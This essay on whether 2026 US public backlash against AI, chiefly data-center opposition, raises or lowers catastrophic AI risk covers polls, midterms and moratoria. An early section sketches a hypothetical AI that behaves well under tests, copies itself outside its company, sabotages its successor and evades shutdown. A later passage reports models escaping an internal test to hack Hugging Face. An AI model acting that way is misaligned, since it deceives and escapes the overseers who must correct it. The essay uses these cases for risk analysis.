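# Would a public backlash against AI lower or raise the risk of catastrophe?

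## What anti-AI backlash is and how it could change the risk of catastrophe

Anti-AI backlash is broad public hostility to artificial intelligence that people express by voting, protesting, lobbying planning boards, boycotting products, suing and, rarely, attacking people. In the United States it became a force in national politics in 2026, mainly through fights over data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. People complain about electricity bills, water, noise, jobs, privacy and children's safety online. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, gives a more general explanation: many Americans doubt that they will be among the winners from AI, judging by the last 20 years of technology.

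Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies worry instead that AI could kill people on an enormous scale or permanently take control away from humanity. People who share this worry disagree about whether the backlash is good news. Some see it as the only political force strong enough to slow the companies down. Others expect it to produce bad laws or push the technology into worse hands.

Backlash is easy to confuse with the concern that opinion polls measure. But people can tell a pollster that AI worries them and never act on it, and general worry can stay flat while hostility to something specific rises. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that in a survey that ended in March 2026, 42% of Americans expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years. In June and July, 39% did, which is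 no real change. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. This opposition is still only an opinion, but it is much closer to action because residents can take it to a town meeting.

Organized advocacy about catastrophic risk is also distinct from the backlash. Safety advocates are people and groups whose main aim is to reduce that risk. Most write papers, brief lawmakers and lobby, though a few, such as the protest group PauseAI, march. A farmer who fights a data center over well water is part of the backlash but is not a safety advocate, even if the farmer and safety advocates support the same moratorium (a temporary legal halt) on building data centers.

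AI companies, investors and friendly politicians also spend money and effort trying to discredit safety advocates who want strict rules. This could be called a backlash too, but its targets are AI's critics. It is harder to separate from the public backlash against AI when people who are angry at AI in general also turn on safety researchers.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance that AI leads to mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Such a catastrophe has never happened, and experts' estimates of its likelihood differ widely. It could happen in three ways.

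AI systems could escape control. Suppose a company lets thousands of copies of a model do its research, and training has left the model with a goal nobody chose. The model behaves well whenever it detects a test. It copies itself to computers outside the company and plants flaws in the successor it is helping to build. By the time the staff notice, they can no longer shut it down.

People could misuse an AI system that does exactly what they ask. The usual example is a small group with little biology training using a model's instructions to make and release a virus worse than any natural one.

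The last possibility is a seizure of power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse. A president or the head of a company could do without that cooperation if they had enough AI systems that obeyed only them and could do the work of soldiers, police and officials.

A measure prompted by backlash can help with one of these and do nothing for another, or make it worse.

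### How hostile Americans are

The most often cited figure is that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center where they live, from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup asked whether people strongly or somewhat favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." It found that 48% were strongly opposed and 23% somewhat opposed, while 27% were in favor, only 7% strongly. Sources disagree about the month of the survey. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), for example, dates it to May. Gallup published the release on May 13 (Jones, 2026) but did the interviews on March 2–18, so the results reflect opinion in March. Views shifted fast enough that year for the two-month error to matter.

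Gallup uses the same wording to ask about nuclear power plants. In the same March survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and the highest opposition Gallup has recorded since it first asked in 2001 is 63%.

Opponents' reasons mostly concern the data center itself. In a follow-up web survey in April, half of the opponents mentioned the resources a data center consumes, with water and energy at 18% each, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were objections to AI itself. The 71% therefore largely reflects opposition to having a large, water-intensive industrial site nearby, and doesn't show that 71% oppose AI.

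In other 2026 polls, between 46% and 75% of respondents opposed local data centers. The lowest figure is from *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank that worked with the polling firm Public First. The highest is from a Heatmap Pro poll that TechRadar (2026) reported. The most recent poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, dates from two weeks after the November elections.

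| Poll | When | Who answered | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | US adults | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | US adults | 61% | 14% |
| Heatmap Pro, in TechRadar | mid-August | registered voters | 75% | 4% (strongly) |
| ITIF | published August 26 | Americans | 46% | 26% |
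| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | likely voters | 57% | 35% |

Gallup and Annenberg polled people in nearly the same weeks of early 2026, but their figures for opposition to a data center were 22 points apart. The most likely cause is that Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed one, which a quarter did in its summer survey. Gallup didn't offer that option, so people without a firm view had to pick a side, and most seem to have leaned against. The share who strongly oppose varies much less: 48% for Gallup, 44% for Annenberg in the summer, 38% for Rasmussen, and 45% in a Decision Desk poll that TechRadar also covers. Strong opposition, at around four in ten or a little more, is therefore probably the more reliable measure.

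Only comparisons within one pollster's series are much use for judging the trend, and they all show the same direction of change. Rasmussen's figure was 52% in July. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports from a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults that the share who call data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in August. The share who call them mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%.

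It is unclear how firm public opposition to data centers is. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people say they know a lot about data centers, and Fortune (2026) reported an advisory firm's finding that only 8% of opponents live near one. These findings could mean that the opposition is weakly held, or that it has become national and no longer depends on local projects. Using AI does not seem to reduce opposition, since Annenberg found it at 60% among heavy users and 64% among people who never use AI.

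Views of AI itself are negative but less one-sided. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% expected AI to have a bad effect on the country, 18% a good one and 35% an equal mix. 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

There is also evidence that people are acting on their opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March 2026, up from 396 groups at the end of 2025. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to early 2025, counted 142 groups in 24 states. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents also collected more than 235,000 petition signatures, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria. The group counts should be read with caution. Data Center Watch is a project of the research firm 10a Labs, which sells the detailed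 version, and the public summary doesn't define an active group, so a nonprofit with lawyers may count the same as a Facebook page. Some of the increase may also come from better searching. Still, it is hard to doubt that opposition grew, because the polls moved in the same direction.

*Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments across hundreds of local government meetings were against new data centers. This is weak evidence of what the average resident thinks, because people with a complaint are more likely to attend, but the people who attend are the ones local boards hear from.

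### Disliking AI and voting on it

Salience is how much an issue affects how people vote or act, as distinct from the opinions they give when asked about it. By most direct measures, AI's salience in 2026 was low. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first at 29%, followed by government ethics and reform at 9%, immigration at 7% and healthcare at 5%. AI did not reach the 4% needed to make the list. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters, and 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, while 6% picked AI or data centers.

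The gap remained just before the vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked far above AI, and another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. On election day, about four in ten voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) named the economy as the top issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

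Still, campaigns treated data centers as an issue that could move votes. Newsweek reported that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against them, and that many of the losing candidates were incumbents with pro-industry records on AI, though Republicans generally did badly that year.

These facts fit together if voters see data centers as part of the cost of living. Someone who blames a nearby data center for a higher electric bill, and votes against a senator because of that bill, will tell an exit pollster that the economy decided their vote. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, had predicted something like this, telling GZERO Media that AI would be "background music" that amplified economic anxieties. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek afterward that the election was about costs and corruption, and counted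 the builders' tax breaks as part of both. We can't tell from the polls whether this explanation is right or the simpler one is, that most people dislike data centers but vote on other issues. Each is probably true of some voters.

In the July survey, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, so both parties could still win votes on the issue. But those voters may want things that have little to do with catastrophic risk. A politician elected to bring down electric bills has no particular reason to care whether the next AI model can help someone make a virus.

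### Six things backlash can change

Public anger at AI can affect the risk of catastrophe only by changing something else. Most of the debate concerns six things it might change: the speed of AI development, who leads it, who is allowed to build AI, how much outsiders can see, how well governments make decisions, and whether the public believes safety advocates.

The most discussed way that a backlash could change the risk is by slowing AI development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, describe the chain of events that Republicans and AI executives feared in August 2026. In it, voters revolt against data centers, and Democrats compete to restrict them. Republicans see candidates punished and back away from the industry. Fewer data centers are built, AI companies run short of compute (the chips and computing capacity they need to train, test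 and run models), and investors start to question the spending. These events would badly hurt the industry, but they could lower the risk of catastrophe if the compute shortage really slows frontier AI (the most capable models of the day and the few companies that build them) and someone uses the extra time to make the systems safer, neither of which is certain.

A slowdown in one country also lets rivals elsewhere catch up. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the hostility to data centers "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment." If that holds, the backlash delays American companies but not their foreign rivals. How bad that is depends on how careful those rivals are and whether a narrower lead makes everyone hurry.

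Backlash can limit which companies build AI by leading to permits, licenses and liability rules that only some can afford. This affects the three kinds of catastrophe differently. Having fewer developers should reduce misuse, because a dangerous model could leak from fewer places. But it also concentrates power, which a seizure of power requires.

Regulators, academics and journalists learn what AI systems can do largely because companies release them and publish test results. Public anger may lead to laws that force companies to disclose more. But a company that expects every disclosure to feed the anger has a reason to publish less, or to use its best model only inside the company (internal deployment).

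A backlash could lead governments to make better or worse decisions about AI. Pressure from voters brings an issue attention, money and staff, which governments need to build state capacity, their practical ability to make and enforce decisions. But it also produces rushed rules that are repealed after the next election.

Suspicion of AI gives safety advocates a larger audience. But it can also lead people to dismiss a warning about loss of control as one more complaint about AI, like its water use, or to see the advocates as part of the problem because they work so closely with AI companies.

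One episode can push several of these in opposite directions. Take a pause on permits for large data centers, which New York and Texas both adopted in 2026. If companies have nowhere else to build, the pause slows them, which may lower the risk. If they build abroad, they hardly slow down, and a foreign government gains leverage over the data centers. In either case, companies that already own many data centers gain an advantage over those that don't, which concentrates the industry. State officials may learn how to regulate AI companies, or they may spend the year on local issues such as groundwater instead.

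On August 18, 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had until then been enthusiastic about data centers, signed an order restricting them. According to VandeHei and Allen, it sets conditions on energy costs, transparency and local communities' say in projects. The order may barely slow development, but it may still teach the state how to get information from developers. By contrast, an arson attack on an AI company's offices would destroy almost none of the company's compute, but it would give the company an excuse for secrecy, and safety advocates would spend months explaining that they were not involved.

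Whether backlash lowers or raises the risk of catastrophe therefore depends on the kind of backlash and how it affects events. A pause on permits and an arson attack may well have opposite effects on the risk.

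## How public hostility can push companies and governments towards caution

The argument for welcoming the backlash is that it penalizes reckless AI development. This argument depends on four premises, all of which must be true.

1. Public hostility raises the political and commercial cost of developing AI recklessly.
2. Companies and officials change their behavior because of that cost.
3. Their changes reach the dangerous work, such as training more capable models and letting them run AI research, and not only the buildings and products that people complain about.
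4. Catastrophe becomes less likely as a result.

Public hostility can constrain AI companies even if they keep their customers, because they also need building permits, grid connections and lenient laws, which only public authorities can give them. Most heavy AI users oppose local data centers but still use AI. A few hundred residents can delay a permit even if they all use AI themselves.

Public relations may also be the cheapest way for companies to respond to public anger. In August 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen, Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, law enforcement and fire departments, while OpenAI courted state and local officials. Neither step changes how a company trains a model. But such gestures may stop working if the anger lasts, and executives privately told the two columnists that they couldn't find a message that would shift opinion fast enough. Elected officials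 also feel the pressure, and they can make rules.

If companies and governments do respond to public hostility, they will probably address what people are angry about. A developer that pays for its own power lines and recycles its water has met the main complaints and can still train the same model. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post on an AI safety forum, suggests that worries about job losses, surveillance and automated decisions could slow the spread of AI into critical areas, which also matters for catastrophic risk. The claim is offered as a suspicion, without supporting argument. A stronger argument is that some laws cover dangerous work whatever complaint prompted them, such as laws that make developers liable for harm or protect employees who report it. The premise that these responses would reduce catastrophic risk is still the weakest of the four.

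A slowdown would be worthless if nobody used the time well. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes a commenter who used to think extra time would not help, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) would have changed nothing. The commenter changed their mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, and now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome. But the same agents speed up everyone else, so extra time helps only if the slowdown slows the race for more capable models more than it slows safety research, which also needs compute.

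### Stigma on AI work

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave an early and strong version of the case in 2023, more as a forecast than a recommendation. Miller argued that people tend to treat harmful things as evil, and that once enough of them had lost jobs to AI or felt betrayed by it, they would treat AI work as evil too. The stigma would then spread from the researchers to everyone who deals with them. Talented people would leave the field or never join it because friends, relatives and possible partners would think less of them. Investors would avoid AI as some already avoid tobacco and weapons. Chip suppliers, law firms, banks and landlords would drop AI clients to protect their reputations. Laws would become easier to pass and enforce, because the public would already agree that AI work was wrong and would report offenders. Miller thought all this could slow AI more than even a strict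 moratorium.

Miller's precedents are chemical weapons, which most people came to see as an outrage after the First World War, and human cloning, which governments restricted from the 1990s. Neither required giving up much. Nobody was making hundreds of billions of dollars from cloning, and the 1925 ban on chemical weapons covered only their use in war, so the great powers kept stockpiling them for decades. AI is worth far more to the people who would have to give it up. VandeHei and Allen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $600 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2026, the same year that opposition to data centers rose steeply. So far, investors have not shunned AI the way some shun tobacco.

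Stigma could also drive out the wrong people, because a researcher who worries about doing harm is more likely to quit than one who doesn't. Miller notes that fields under long-standing stigma, such as the study of race differences, end up with people who are hard to shame, and takes this as a sign that AI researchers, who are used to admiration, would give way quickly. But if those who give way are the conscientious ones, the companies would keep a smaller and less careful staff.

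Miller's hope for an international ban also depends on the stigma taking hold in both China and the United States. In the discussion under *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, its author cites a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 80% of Chinese respondents said AI products excited them, compared with 34% of Americans.

### Permission, promises and friction

The forum post claims much less than Miller did. It was written when AI was such a minor public concern that fewer than 0.5% of Americans told Gallup that computers or technology was the country's most important problem. The post describes three ways even vague dislike of AI could slow unsafe development.

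One way public hostility can encourage caution is by making insiders with leverage more likely to use it, because they expect the public to take their side. The post's historical example is the journalism about monopolies in the early 1900s, which drew on public resentment, increased it, and made it easier for Theodore Roosevelt to break up the trusts. Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden also leaked secrets partly because they expected the message to resonate. The example from AI is weaker. The post credits the AI safety community with making people like Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feel able to leave and speak out. But OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, and the support came from a few thousand like-minded people, not from the general public. Whistleblowers may be helped more by a small community that will hire them than by widespread public approval.

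Companies also want to please the public, so they make promises that activists, investors and regulators can later quote back at them. The post's example is the oil industry. BP rebranded itself "Beyond Petroleum," and ExxonMobil published climate risk reports in 2018 after years of pressure from investors. The author grants that this was partly greenwashing but thinks the alternative was no change at all. BP's later conduct counts against that optimism. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% within ten years, but it lowered the target in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, even though campaigners quoted the promise at every step.

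AI companies have made promises that matter more for catastrophe than Meta's fund does. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the danger level its policy calls critical. In July 2026, two of its models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed that line, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. The pledge gave critics a standard to apply, as the forum post predicts. But OpenAI first published such a policy in 2023, well before the fights over data centers, so the public hostility of 2026 can't have produced it.

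The last mechanism is legal friction. City councils ban facial recognition, state attorneys general open investigations because voters like them, and Californians regulate Silicon Valley directly through ballot initiatives. The post's strongest point is that friction works even when a particular measure fails. A company that sees hostile voters will infer that an official at risk of losing office may campaign against AI, and that any accident will make punishment more likely. It may then spend more on safety, or at least on public relations. The effect on caution depends on how much of the money goes to each, and the post gives no evidence on this.

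### Whether the public stops things more easily than it starts them

The forum post calls unpopularity "an asymmetric advantage," arguing that public opinion is better at blocking change than at producing it. Its examples are the failed attempt to repeal Obamacare and the Keystone XL pipeline, which opponents eventually defeated. By the same reasoning, a hostile public can obstruct AI companies but is unlikely to force a bad law through Congress. If this is right, safety advocates can encourage public hostility without much fear that it will lead to bad laws.

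The claim had an early test in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, a form of federal preemption. Forty state attorneys general opposed the clause, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the clause's main backer in the Senate, but abandoned it a day later after those opponents objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

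Ordinary voters played a limited part in this because few of them were thinking about AI. The pressure came mainly from organized groups and from state officials defending their own powers. But those groups could truthfully tell senators that the public wanted more regulation of AI, and no senator had a popular argument for the other side. The margin also makes opposition look stronger than it was, because once the clause was sure to lose, its supporters had no reason to keep voting for it. Cruz voted to remove it too.

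The vote is good but narrow evidence for the asymmetry. Opponents blocked a change that the industry wanted, and state laws survived, but the vote created no new safety rules. It also didn't end the attempt to override state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The campaign against the Keystone XL pipeline had the same limits. Opponents fought the project for more than ten years. President Obama rejected it in 2015, Trump approved it in 2017, and Biden revoked its permit in 2021, which ended the project. Over the same period, American oil production roughly doubled.

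Resistance to change protects whatever already exists. It works against a company that wants to build a new data center, but a company that trains a more dangerous model in a data center it already owns doesn't need anyone's permission. Restricting that training would take a new law, such as compulsory testing or licensing, and resistance to change works against the people who want the law. Voters followed this pattern in November 2026. Local ballot measures against specific projects won 79% on average, while measures that only set up a procedure for approving projects won 51%. Congress couldn't even pass a popular bill to protect households from the cost of grid upgrades for data centers. Newsweek describes the bill as a last-ditch Republican effort to escape blame.

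The other half of the claim, that the public rarely pushes legislators into bad laws, is also doubtful. The post itself lists the European Union's privacy and AI laws as products of negative sentiment that may have backfired. Legislators in two states responded to anger about data centers by pausing permits within months, so the public can get legislators to act quickly when it wants something stopped.

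### What the 2026 elections showed politicians

If officials fear losing office for being on the wrong side of public opinion about AI, the November elections should have made them more cautious. Democrats won both houses of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that they also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all data center hot spots, on platforms that took a hard line against the industry. Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026) reports that all three new governors promised moratoria.

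Estimates of how much AI affected these results depend on how pollsters ask the question. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares the main surveys, including the NBC News exit poll, the AP Voter Poll and a national TrueDot.ai survey that OpenAI paid for.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% (23% crucial) |
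| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | about 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, asked first whether there was any influence | there was some influence | 33% |
| TrueDot | data centers were the most important issue | 3% |

TrueDot split its sample at random, asked one half how much data centers had influenced their vote, and let the other half say first that they hadn't. The share reporting an influence was 57% in the first half and 33% in the second. NBC's 56% is probably inflated by its wording too, because its question encourages people to give every issue some credit. In the same exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said so of the cost of living. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low number, but the random split makes the experiment hard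 to dismiss.

Even 33% would overstate the share of votes that data centers changed, because someone can truthfully say data centers influenced a vote they would have cast for the Democrat anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, but that most Republicans opposed one and still voted Republican.

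Newsweek tried to measure the effect on incumbents. It scores every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) on votes and public statements. Of the 15 House Republicans on its list of defeated incumbents, 13 (87%) were boosters. For the Senate, Newsweek writes that two of five defeated Republicans were boosters, "or 60 percent," but two of five is 40%. The figure reaches 60% only if it includes Senator Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek adds because he took the industry's campaign money, not because of a booster score.

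To interpret the House figure, we would need to know the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which Newsweek doesn't give. If three quarters of House Republicans were boosters, 15 picked at random would include 13 or more boosters almost a quarter of the time. If 60% were, that would happen about 3% of the time. So 13 of 15 could be chance or a fairly strong sign of a real difference, depending on that share. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the industry's political committees also lost, and that finding needs the same comparison.

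A wave election makes it harder to tell whether Republicans lost because of their records on AI. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites the Associated Press's count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts flipped. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas, their first there since 1932. A swing that large defeats Republicans with every kind of record on AI. Newsweek's scores also show that party predicts a member's stance on data centers, so the defeated Republicans will mostly be data center supporters even if no voter cared about the issue. An analyst would have to compare Republicans in similar districts who differed on AI, and see whether its supporters lost more ground.

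In the closest available comparison, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising did worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Its writer thinks the issue mattered, but suggests that the ads no longer set candidates apart because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers. Campaigns may also have used the ads most in the hardest races. However, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports an exit poll, published by the advocacy group Climate Power, in which battleground voters favored Democrats on data centers by 21 points. The group has a stake in the result, and voters who favored Democrats on the issue may not have voted for them because of it.

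Whether backlash makes officials cautious depends less on its true effect on elections than on what politicians believe about that effect, and many had made up their minds before anyone voted. In 2025, Governor Shapiro boasted that Amazon's $20 billion plan to build in Pennsylvania was the largest private investment in the state's history. By August 2026, when he signed the order restricting data centers, he was attacking "predatory developers" and the Republican candidate for governor was campaigning for a halt to data centers. In Wisconsin, VandeHei and Allen report, the Republican candidate Tom Tiffany, a close ally of Trump, ran ads against a Democrat for being too friendly to the industry. Lundry mentions a memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers an anchor around the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who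 said on election night, "I do not work for data centers" (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*).

Shapiro's reversal is good evidence that politicians respond to public hostility, because a rival was about to benefit from it, but poor evidence that their response limits dangerous AI development. Shapiro's order and the new governors' promises cover whether and how companies build data centers, and leave them free to train what they like in the ones they have. The strictest American limits on frontier models that year were a response to a demonstration of what a model could do, rather than to public hostility. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Trump administration began acting as a gatekeeper after Anthropic disclosed in April that an unreleased model could find and exploit security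 flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades.

### Whether the employees' letter owed anything to public anger

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that automated AI research could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such research. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. If public hostility makes insiders feel freer to speak out, this letter, published midway through the year of the backlash, is a likely place to see that effect.

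The signers' explanations hardly mention the public. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a race that no company would leave on its own. Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace of progress a shock. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest, saying in a comment that thezvi quotes that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress. That means the public should decide, which is different from responding to its anger.

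The timing also suggests another cause, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only a week earlier. The breach can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause, and the organizers probably began collecting more than a thousand names before July 21. These events all took place inside the industry, though. Axios writes that local data center opponents, AI skeptics and academics once led the campaign for a slowdown that company scientists were now taking up, but it gives no sign that these earlier campaigners influenced the scientists.

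The signers also didn't need the public's protection, at least on paper. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape its wording. An earlier letter is a better example of insiders speaking against their employers' interests. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that almost a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. The companies were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time. Many signers of the July letter were careful even with their employers' support. In a launch-day copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signers are anonymous.

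Public hostility may still have had a weaker influence, by making the companies readier to endorse a letter that put them on the side of caution. Altman was talking to lawmakers who had watched the polls turn. The signers didn't mention the hostility, but this proves little because they had a reason to distance themselves from it. Thezvi notes that some opponents dismissed the letter as joining forces with the "anti-datacenter crowd." A link to the backlash was a liability for people who wanted the White House to listen in July 2026, three months before an election in which the president was defending data centers.

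## How far blocking data centers would slow frontier AI

Of the backlash's targets, data centers come closest to being indispensable to AI companies. Developers have improved their models largely by using more compute, so refusing them permission to build data centers should slow that improvement. Opponents have already won enough local fights to allow a rough estimate of how much delay those wins cause.

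### What opponents have blocked

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and almost all of the results went against the industry. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, lists 41 measures and counts 40 in which voters favored limits (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Lundry, who built a tracker for the votes, counts 46 of 47. Judging by the category totals, Lundry's six additional measures are four town moratoria in Maine, a ban and an advisory question. The one exception in both lists is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects. Another published count is 44 of 47.

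The figure of 44 comes from the media organization More Perfect Union. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) write in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* that 44 of 47 measures passed, but also that all but one passed, with officials still counting votes on eight. Their total of about 266,000 votes is close to Lundry's 260,000, so they probably used the same list before the counting ended. "Passed" is also the wrong word for 13 of the measures, because a yes vote on those would have allowed or supported a data center, and opponents won by defeating them.

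Many of the bans apply to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, which Slade and colleagues equate to the use of about 18,000 homes. The largest AI campuses draw a gigawatt or more, so a town that adopts this limit rules out a frontier training site. But each ban covers one town or county, and some votes are not binding. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) classes 10 of the year's 50 measures as advisory. Other votes came after the dispute had ended, as in Wilmington, Ohio, where about 80% of voters chose to overturn four rezonings for data centers months after the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart.

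States can close off much more land. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium, which blocks new large data centers for up to a year. The legislature had also passed a one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act without it (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). Her order halted about $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the power grid until the state finishes an energy audit.

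Maine's legislature went further than New York's order and passed a bill, LD 307, to pause construction until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, so the idea may return. In Ohio, campaigners for a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July and are now aiming for November 2027.

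A national halt is much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. In July a moratorium still had few supporters in Congress (Siegel and Portuondo 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). After the elections, leading and incoming House Democrats called for one (News From The States 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who campaigned for a federal moratorium, under a tenth of its members. The calls come mostly from Democrats, which worries safety advocates who don't want their cause to become partisan. President Trump could also veto any bill, and has said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and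 poor" (quoted in Uko 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

### How companies would cope with a halt

Even a strict halt on new construction would affect compute slowly. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would normally finish sites that already had permits, so total compute would keep growing for perhaps another year or two. After that, companies could still replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity, which would keep compute growing, but much more slowly.

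Companies could also move compute between uses, since the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. A company short of compute could raise its prices, limit free use and give the chips to its researchers. Frontier developers can also outbid most other businesses for rented capacity. The shortage would therefore affect ordinary users and smaller firms before it affected frontier training. Companies could only take so much compute away from customers, though, because customers' payments help fund the training.

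Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing compute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a company whose compute stayed flat for two years could train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. Developers can also improve the software around a model, such as the program that lets it use tools and check its own work, without training a new one.

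Algorithms improve partly because compute grows. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and some methods help mainly at large scale. The MIT research group FutureTech compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that could not scale up its training runs would find fewer gains like that.

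Finally, a company could build abroad. All of this makes the effect of a halt smaller than the value of the canceled buildings suggests.

### What one quarter of opposition costs the industry

Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That value equals almost nine-tenths of an average quarter's AI investment in the United States that year, based on Goldman Sachs's estimate of about $600 billion for the year, or $150 billion a quarter.

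That comparison is misleading because the $130 billion is the full cost of projects that developers would have built over several years, while the $600 billion is one year's spending. The $130 billion total also doesn't separate cancelled projects from those that start late or move to the next county. Some of the delays may have nothing to do with opponents. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could arrive late. Developers are also contesting refusals and have won some of those disputes, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

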